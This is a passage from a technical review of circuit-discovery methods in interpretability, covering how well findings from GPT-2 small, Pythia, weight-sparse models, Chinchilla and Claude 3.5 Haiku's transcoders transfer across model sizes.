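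The study tests whether the usual faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. It ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a fourth method 30 times each on every task, then measured how well each circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced that behaviour less well. The average loss from these errors was less than two percentage points, so many of them involved circuits of nearly equal quality.

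The study attributes part of the problem to how researchers test circuits. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs, which affects some circuits more than others. In 100 selected errors, the team restored some of the original values outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

The study also compared the published circuits with those found by four automatic methods. On IOI, the published circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, better than the average for any of the four methods. On the Python task, the published circuit matched the model only 34% of the time, and three of the four methods did slightly better on average. Scoring those three by their overlap with the published circuit would penalize them for some of the edges that may have made them better. The published circuit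 for IOI is therefore a much more reliable standard than the one for the Python task, although matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the same mechanism.

### Companies that choose small models

Some companies with the resources to study bigger models also test methods on small ones. The interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small to see whether Anthropic's circuit-tracing method would recover a known circuit. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the Greater-Than task because researchers had already worked out much of its circuit, and because that circuit relies on MLPs, the part of the model that transcoders imitate.

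Goodfire's transcoder has 589,824 features. By the same calculation as before, it has about 3.4B parameters, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small.

Some of the transcoder's features responded to larger numbers, as expected, but they didn't fully match the earlier account. In the original circuit, individual neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. One of Goodfire's most influential features raised the scores of large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could boost 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711. The earlier study had combined results from many prompts, so the mismatch could come from the choice of prompt as well as from the transcoder. Goodfire might not have noticed the mismatch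 in a model without a known circuit.

OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which have most of their weights fixed at zero, are also small. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as otherwise very similar in design to GPT-2. With fewer connections, each neuron should be easier to understand. Most of the models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, and they are trained only on Python code. OpenAI's download page for one of them, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists 0.4B parameters. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which would be about 400,000 weights in a model of that size.

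The resulting circuits can be tiny. One model uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Other circuits were harder to isolate. OpenAI's researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day.

Although OpenAI has access to its own largest models, it chose small ones, mainly because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability. GPUs are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train frontier models this way, but they hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level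 of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for the same patterns in larger models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) uses one of these models to test a method for interpreting individual weights. The researchers had a language model describe when each weight in a sample of the nonzero weights matters, then checked the descriptions on new text. About 15% of the weights passed. In a separate pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. The researchers hope to apply the method to frontier models once there is a suitable way to break down those models' weights.

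### Is one shared test model enough?

Wang and colleagues compare GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology. Biologists learn a lot from studying a few species closely, partly because each experiment can build on earlier ones. Similarly, ACDC, EAP and the 2026 recovery study could all use the IOI circuit without finding it again, and Goodfire could compare its features with neurons that others had already described.

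Small models also allow more thorough experiments. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* retrained all of GPT-2's parameters so that the model would use fewer attention connections. For the 7B version of OLMo, it trained only a small set of added parameters, which took less compute. Both models ended up using less than 0.5% of their attention connections with little loss of performance, so in this case the result from the smaller model also held for the larger one.

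Researchers who test new methods first on GPT-2 small may end up with methods that suit that model and a handful of tasks. This could happen with ACDC, which is sensitive to its settings, because researchers naturally keep the settings that reproduce the known circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than tasks are also alike, since both use short, formulaic sentences and test a single prediction. But they exercise different parts of the model, because the published IOI circuit consists of attention heads while Greater-Than relies on MLPs.

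Many models newer than GPT-2 encode word positions differently and use a different kind of MLP. One of CircuitKIT's better-tested algorithms, which splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts, handles both only approximately. A test on GPT-2 wouldn't reveal any errors this causes.

Artificial models with known circuits provide a reliable answer key, but they may make methods look better than they are. In the recovery study, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs on the four language-model tasks and in 8.7% on the artificial ones. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to keep testing on models trained on ordinary text.

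GPT-2 small is a good model for testing a circuit method first, but a poor one for the final test. A method that misses the well-established parts of the IOI circuit probably has something wrong with it, but finding them shows only that the method works on one task in one old model. CircuitKIT offers little more evidence than that for seven of its thirteen algorithms. The circuit may differ even in other GPT-2 models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to the names.

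## Pythia: whether circuits stay the same as models grow

Researchers found the published IOI circuit in a single model with 124M parameters. To find out whether larger models do the task the same way, they need models that differ in little besides size, and Pythia is a common choice. In Pythia models up to 2.8B parameters, the steps of the IOI algorithm stay much the same, while the attention heads that perform them change. This is good evidence about models of similar size and design, but weak evidence about those a hundred times larger.

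### What the suite provides

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of models in eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters. The team trained them all on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. They also published 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights saved during training. They trained a second set of eight models on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.

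Biderman and colleagues put consistency across model sizes ahead of performance. For example, they used one batch size for every model and ran attention and MLP layers in parallel, which earlier work had advised against for models below 6B parameters. They also used separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because earlier work suggested that this makes a model easier to interpret.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
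|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

A Pythia model with more parameters can have a much smaller graph to search for circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues count about 10,000 edges in Pythia-1B and 81,000 in Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B even has fewer attention heads than Pythia-160M, because its designers made its layers wider instead of adding more of them.

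Researchers need checkpoints to find out when a circuit forms, and they need the training text to find out how a word's frequency in training affects it. Much larger open models than Pythia existed in 2023, but with fewer checkpoints. By Biderman and colleagues' count, the OPT and BLOOM suites reached about 175B parameters but offered as few as two and eight checkpoints per model, respectively. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) chose Pythia over three other suites because of its checkpoints and its public, identical data order. Most of the paper's experiments still used only seven checkpoints because of their cost.

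The Pythia suite has since gained smaller models. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used sizes from 14M to 12B. Other open model families, including OLMo, now have public training checkpoints too, but a researcher who needs a full training history still can't switch to the most capable open-weight model.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of the six Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B. They used four tasks, for a total of 3,696 combinations of model, checkpoint and task. Two of the tasks were IOI and Greater-Than. The third was choosing a pronoun, such as "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", and the fourth was making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are".

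The researchers used EAP-IG because patching every edge would have been too slow. For each combination, they kept just enough of the highest-scoring edges for the circuit to reach at least 80% of the full model's performance. They measured how well the 6.9B and 12B models did the tasks but did not look for circuits in them, because that would have taken too much compute.

The models acquired the relevant heads at similar points in training, regardless of size. In most of them, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Using a different method, Xu found similar timing for induction circuits, which formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For comparison, 2 billion tokens is 0.7% of Pythia's training.

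The heads that filled each role changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that role late in training just as another head took it on. Performance on the tasks held steady throughout these changes.

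Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M by hand to see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They split the circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing that signal to the name movers, and producing the answer. Most of the head types were already known from GPT-2 small. The last step uses both name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of the repeated name.

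For each step, the researchers used path patching to measure how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected types, and they repeated this throughout training for every model size from 160M to 2.8B. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last of these steps. It didn't drop suddenly in any model when heads changed roles.

The algorithm differed between some models. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy suppression heads help Pythia with IOI, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the correct name.

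The claim of consistency in the paper's title also rests on fewer than four tasks, because Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm through training only for IOI. A score of 50% means that heads fitting none of the known types account for half of the effect at that step. The tests could only recognise head types that researchers had already described, so if the 2.8B model had an extra mechanism of its own, it would appear as an unexplained remainder.

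### Different circuits for the same computation

Tigges and colleagues found that different heads do the same job at different points in training. In related work, Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether a single fully trained model has two mechanisms for a task if two circuits for that task contain different edges.

The researchers used a copying task that has nothing to do with meaning. The model reads five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then reads the first five words again and has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by frequency and added a control condition that drew from all four.

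This design depends on public training data. Pythia's tokenizer and the Pile are both available, so the researchers could count how often each token occurs in the models' training text. If the training data had been secret, they would have had to estimate these frequencies from other text.

They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five models from 70M to 1.4B, with new words each time, which gave the 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and very little from word frequency.

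The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. The researchers took the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges found in all five and the whole circuit.

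A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model in six of the transformers, and in all six the same test found circuits that differed in both structure and function. A smaller repeat on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models again found that circuits with different edges mostly worked on each other's inputs.

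A different list of edges in a bigger model is not enough to show a different mechanism. This strengthens the case for applying results from small models to large ones, but it also makes the models harder to compare. Two circuits from the same band shared 79.5% of their edges in Pythia-70M, about twice the figure for Pythia-1.4B. If overlap keeps falling as models grow, a single extracted circuit will become weaker evidence of which connections a large model needs.

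Extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each, which limited the researchers to three runs per condition. They recommend at least five for models with 1B or more parameters.

### Do larger models have larger circuits?

Tigges and colleagues report that circuit size rises with model size. The correlation between the two was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than result would qualify.

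The 75 copying circuits show no such steady growth. ACDC kept about 3,500 edges in Pythia-410M but only about 900 in Pythia-1B, which has fewer layers and heads. The size of these circuits may depend more on the model's number of components than on its number of parameters.

The choice of method may also affect how much circuits appear to grow. On the copying task, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC's circuit to reach half of the model's accuracy in Pythia-70M, and five times as many in Pythia-1.4B. A method that becomes less efficient in bigger models will find bigger circuits there even if the underlying mechanism hasn't grown. This could account for some of the increase in circuit size that Tigges and colleagues saw, since they used EAP-IG, though on other tasks.

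Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn against pooling results from models of different sizes, and name the Tigges study as an example. In their data, one pair of circuit measurements had a correlation of 0.96 when all models were pooled, but an average correlation of 0.01 within individual models. The warning applies less to claims about size itself, because testing them requires comparing models of different sizes. But six models are too few to separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of depth, width and number of heads.

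### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh attributes most of the difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 circuits to the design of the models' attention heads, and argues that researchers have been focusing on the wrong variable.

For each position in the text, an attention head uses three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. The head compares the current position's query with the keys to determine how much information to copy from each position's value. In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. In Qwen2.5-7B, each layer has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values, so seven query heads share each set.

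Venkatesh switched off heads one after another, starting with those that seemed most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of a model's performance.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

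The induction task used random sequences with a repeated token, and the factual recall task used questions that all three models in a family could answer. The paper gives two different figures for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

On all three tasks, Qwen2.5 needed fewer ablations than Pythia at a comparable size. Size had no consistent effect within either family. Pythia-6.9B needed fewer ablations than Pythia-160M on IOI and factual recall, but more than Pythia-1.4B on all three tasks. These results count against the common assumption that circuits always spread out as models grow.

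These results are weaker evidence about grouped-query attention. As Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would take matched models trained with and without it. The factual-recall prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions, and each family had its own set of facts.

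The Qwen2.5 and Pythia counts are not directly comparable. Switching off one shared set of keys and values in these Qwen2.5 models disables all six or seven query heads that use it. So six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could disable as many as 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-6.9B. Part of the apparent concentration may come from counting a group as one head.

It is also unclear whether the single Qwen2.5 heads are specific to their tasks. In both the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important heads for IOI and for factual recall are in the first layer, where damage could disrupt almost anything the model does later. Venkatesh found that switching off a random head in a middle layer did not harm IOI, but a better check would be to switch off the first-layer heads and test the model on unrelated text.

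Studies of the same family also report different numbers of heads. Xu found that three heads in Pythia-1B accounted for 94% of the effect of ablating its induction circuit, far fewer than the 22 in Venkatesh's test of Pythia-1.4B. The two studies measured different things, and Pythia-1B completed only about 4% of Xu's random sequences correctly even before ablation. Showing that one model's circuit is more concentrated than another's requires running the same test on both.

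### A Google DeepMind method tested on Pythia

Industry researchers also use the Pythia suite. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a faster substitute for activation patching on Pythia models from 410M to 12B. The company had already studied circuits in Chinchilla, its own 70B model.

Their paper illustrates why an exhaustive search is impractical at that size. With a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, and patching them all at one run per second would take about 85 years.

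Attribution patching avoids this, but Kramár and colleagues found two ways it can miss important components. The first occurs when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position. A tiny change to the head's query or keys then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though swapping in a quite different query could move its attention elsewhere. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights with the new query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model.

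The second problem is cancellation. A component may raise the answer's score directly but lower it through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. The researchers therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Pythia-12B needs 36 backward passes, a tiny fraction of the passes in a full sweep.

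The researchers compared the methods by how many runs each needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, and the corrections improved it further. They found the true effects by patching components directly, which took so much computation that many of the tests used a single pair of prompts. Smaller models were useful because direct patching took less computation on them, so the researchers could check the methods' results.

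The method finds important components but does not by itself explain how they form a circuit. Kramár and colleagues think their results will probably carry over to other language model families, but they say they can't rule out different behaviour in state-of-the-art models.

### From small models to large ones

Some evidence supports using small models to learn about large ones. The main steps of the IOI algorithm recur in Pythia models across a seventeenfold range of sizes. Xu found a small induction circuit that mattered causally in every model tested, including OLMoE, which has 7B total parameters. Attribution patching worked in models with up to 12B parameters. Tigges and colleagues conclude that findings from small models can sometimes apply to larger ones, which could save a great deal of computation.

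However, the tasks in these studies make it more likely that circuits will look the same across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, and all but the 70M model reached about the same performance. Kramár and colleagues also chose their factual prompts so that Pythia-410M would do well on them. A task that a 160M model can solve may have one natural solution, which larger models would probably learn too. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. If only large models can do a task, small models have no circuit for it that could carry over.

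Agreement within Pythia is also close to a best case, since the models share the same data, tokenizer and basic design. Xu cites a companion paper in which models from different families used different attention patterns for the same task. If changing the family at 1B can change the attention patterns, a much larger model that was also trained differently could differ even more.

Some patterns already break within the range that researchers have studied:

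- Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on some tasks became linked to how often the relevant terms appeared in training, but mainly in models of 2.8B or more. Someone who stopped at 1.4B would have largely missed it.
- In Xu's study, the share of heads that stood out on a test for induction was about 18% in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then 26% in Pythia-1B.
- In Venkatesh's study, the most important IOI head was in the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and the first layer of the two larger Qwen2.5 models.
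- Pythia models from 410M to 2.8B learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at a pace closer to that of the 160M model.

The last of these is especially awkward because Tigges and colleagues did not look for circuits in the 6.9B and 12B models, the two sizes whose behaviour departs from the trend.

Pythia-6.9B has 43 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, and a trillion-parameter model would have 145 times as many as Pythia-6.9B. No result in these studies gives a reason to expect a pattern to hold over the second increase because it held over the first.

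A circuit from a small model is best treated as a hypothesis about a larger one. Researchers can use it to decide which types of head to look for and to predict what should happen when they switch those heads off, which is much easier than starting from nothing. Testing for the three IOI steps in a finished model requires only the weights and enough computing power to run the patches, not checkpoints or training data. The two largest Pythia models would be an obvious place to start.

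## Chinchilla: a 70-billion-parameter closed model studied by its developer

When researchers published the first circuits in GPT-2 small, it was unclear whether their methods would work on a model hundreds of times larger. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested them on Chinchilla, a 70B model that their employer, Google DeepMind, has never released (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). The methods identified a small set of components that produce the model's answer, but the team's explanation of what the most interesting ones compute was only partly right.

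### A task that only the largest model could do

Lieberum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), then ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. A model has to work out which option is right and then find that option's letter. They studied only the second step, using six topics on which Chinchilla does especially well.

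The team needed a large model because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do this step. It scored three sizes on how often the model ranked the right letter highest, and separately on how often it ranked the text of the right option highest. Guessing would score 25%.

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

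The 7B model seems to have stored some of the answers without being able to turn them into letters. A synthetic test that requires no factual knowledge supports this. The task was to pick which of four options matched a given string, such as "concent", and only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models had learned to answer with a letter, but they spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D.

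Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appeared only at 70B because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network. Later models support this view. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model could match answers to letters. Olmo 7B's accuracy on a similar test rose from near chance to near perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Multiple-choice answering is now a standard task in *MIB*, where Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B do it well, so studying this skill no longer requires a 70B model.

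### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. The team began with logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds directly to the score of each possible answer. Because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, each component's share of the logits is

contribution = W × output / s

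where W is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits and s is a scaling factor that the model computes for each prompt. The team then subtracted the component's average contribution to the four letters, which left a measure of how strongly it favours the right one. This also removed components that only tell the model to answer with a letter, several of which the team had noticed earlier.

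One run per prompt measures every component's contribution. Averaged over 128 prompts, 80% of the total positive contribution came from 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of those in the model.

Next, the team tested the 45 components with activation patching. They replaced each component's activation with its activation from another question and measured how far the answer moved towards that question's letter. This captures a component's total effect, including its effect through later layers. The total effects matched the direct contributions only loosely. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, which the team could not explain. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect but a small direct one, because later heads use its output. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance.

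The team also looked at where the heads attend from the last token, and sorted most of them into four rough groups:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whatever the answer is.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen an answer that is already there.

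The correct letter heads seemed closest to a general method for answering these questions. But each label comes before its option's text, and the model processes text from left to right, so the activations at "B" contain no information about that option's text. The model has therefore probably selected an option before these heads attend to its letter.

The team traced the inputs of the correct letter heads backwards and found heads they call content gatherers, including the one in layer 24. These attend to the end of the right option's text and bring information about it to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it to find the label. This part of the analysis was preliminary and did not establish how content gatherers recognise the right option. The rest of the circuit remained unknown.

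### What the correct letter heads compute

To find out what information the correct letter heads use, the team collected their queries, keys and values on 1,024 prompts. They split each query q and key k into an average (q̄, k̄) and a deviation from it (δq, δk). The product that determines the head's attention then becomes

q·k = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

Only the last term distinguished the right label from the others. The team then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the heads' queries, keys and values varied most. Three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation in the queries and keys and 80% to 90% in the values. On ordinary questions, the heads worked as well with these three dimensions as with the original 128.

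In this smaller space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the cluster for the right answer, though less neatly. This suggested a simple algorithm in which the query encodes a position, such as "second item in the list", and the head finds the label with that position and copies it to the output.

If this explanation were complete, the heads should work with any set of labels. To test this, the team changed the prompts and measured the loss, the negative log probability of the right label. Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. But when the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, patching in the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself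 did poorly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to help.

With the new labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were closer to their averages, so the right label stood out less. The heads therefore seem to use a mixture of "second item" and "labelled B". Lieberum and colleagues wrote the algorithm as a few lines of pseudocode, but they warn that its simple variable names hide this mixture. The pseudocode would not accurately describe what the heads do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

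In the patching results, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect when B was the right answer. The team did not know why, but suspected that other components were compensating for the patch, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

### Multiple-choice circuits in open models

Outsiders could not repeat the study without Chinchilla's weights, just as they cannot repeat Anthropic's later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could only look for similar circuits in other models.

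Wiegreffe and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with Qwen2.5 1.5B. They patched activations between copies of a question that listed the options in different orders. As in Chinchilla, a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect, and some favoured particular letters. In Olmo, a single head in layer 24 of 32 was mainly responsible for carrying the choice of answer. Olmo's MLPs raised the scores of all four letters, whereas most of the 13 MLPs in Chinchilla's circuit favoured one or two.

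*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports further evidence that models choose an option before its letter. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, then shuffled the labels. The probes could decode the position of the right option just after the model had processed the last option, but could decode its letter only near the end of the prompt. This fits the sequence in Chinchilla, where content gatherers come before correct letter heads. However, patching the signal at the earlier point barely changed the answer, so a probe's success there does not show that the model uses that signal directly.

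In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) examined 24 open models with 1.5B to 72B parameters. For each head, they checked how often the option whose key best matched the final query was correct. The clearest difference from Chinchilla was where the heads attended. The best heads usually attended to the line break after the correct option's text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys at the labels were almost useless unless the prompt included worked examples, whereas Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads attended to the labels even without worked examples.

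Tulchinskii and colleagues included Llama models with 70B parameters and a Qwen model with 72B, so their study covers models as large as Chinchilla. But comparing queries and keys doesn't show whether a head affects the answer. They tested for that effect by switching heads off in three models with 7B or 8B parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell to near chance. In the other two, which were trained further after the base model, switching off the heads sometimes did no more damage than switching off the same number of random heads.

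In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how a persuasive passage makes a model abandon a correct answer, using four models from 4B to 12B. The passage acts mainly through a few "decision heads", which attend to the end of an option's text and copy that option's identity. They concluded that these heads are closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. The studies may therefore have found different stages of the same process, which would explain why the heads attend to different places.

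Sun and colleagues also examined a step that the Chinchilla study had left unresolved. They found that a single direction in the activations at the end of each option largely controls which option the decision heads attend to. Changing the activations along that direction changed the model's choice.

Overall, results from the open models support the outline of the Chinchilla circuit, in which a few heads matter most and choosing an option is partly separate from choosing its letter. They don't confirm the details of the correct letter heads. None of these four studies repeated the compression test with randomised labels on a model of Chinchilla's size.

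### Would more compute have helped?

Infrastructure and manual work seem to have been bigger obstacles than compute. Logit attribution needed only one run per prompt and left just 45 components to patch. Nanda, a co-author of the paper, reported in a post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that nothing fundamental broke at 70B, but complained about the infrastructure and many months of manual work. The team had to redesign its software extensively for large models and needed colleagues' help with DeepMind's own model code.

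More compute could have made the circuit more complete. The team treated each MLP as a single unit, for example, although they thought individual neurons or groups of neurons would be more informative. They also patched only the heads they had identified using logit attribution, plus some of the inputs to the correct letter heads.

Google DeepMind probably had enough compute to patch every head. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues patched each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of prompts, or 512,000 patches. All their work on that model took about 25 GPU-hours. Chinchilla has five times as many heads and about nine times as many parameters. If GPU time rises in proportion to both, the same sweep would take roughly 1,100 GPU-hours at most.

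But a longer list of heads would not have explained what the correct letter heads compute. A reply under Nanda's post suggests why their features are mixed. If the second option in the training data is always labelled B, a model can answer correctly without distinguishing "look for B" from "look for the second option". Testing this would mean training a model on questions with randomised labels. Training a 70B model this way would take a lot of compute, but a first test could use a much smaller one.

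Small models also have trouble with unusual labels. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in late layers. Wong and colleagues found that shuffling the labels substantially changed how Qwen3 8B represented them but affected Llama 3.2 3B less. The weights of all these models fit on a single 80 GB GPU, so neither model size nor a shortage of compute is enough to explain the mixed features.

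These results fit Nanda's 2023 guess that features are messy at every size. Nanda became somewhat more confident that researchers could work on small models, where experiments give faster feedback.

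## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a production model studied by its developer

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuits from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight model it had released in October 2024 and was still selling. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps behind individual answers, using the cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues described in a companion paper. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic did much of the method's development on a small research model, although it had the weights of its larger ones.

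### Training a substitute for the MLPs

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder.

At each layer ℓ, the transcoder multiplies the residual stream x by a matrix of learned weights and sets any result below a threshold to zero. This gives the list of feature activations a:

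a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

The transcoder then estimates the MLP's output at that layer by adding contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the estimate ŷ and the MLP's real output y:

L_reconstruction = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over all layers

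The sparsity loss penalises features for being active:

L_sparsity = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i), summed over all features i

Here a_i is a feature's activation and ‖w_i‖ is the size of its output weights across all the layers it writes to. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Because tanh flattens near 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly a count of active features.

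Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes on Haiku and on the 18-layer research model. The table compares the largest transcoder for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10M | 30M |
| Training tokens | About 3B | About 16B |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's but reproduced its model less accurately. The 50% next-token agreement reported earlier applies only to the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues measured it on prompts selected because the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. They left out easier tokens because those would have revealed little.

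### Building a graph for one prompt

The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, run a prompt, record which features are active, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder misses. They also freeze the attention patterns (each head's weights over the positions) and the divisors that the model uses to rescale the residual stream.

Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

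A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, for example, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, so the graph accounts for the whole of it. Some of that input may come from error terms, which have no incoming edges and so cannot be traced any further back.

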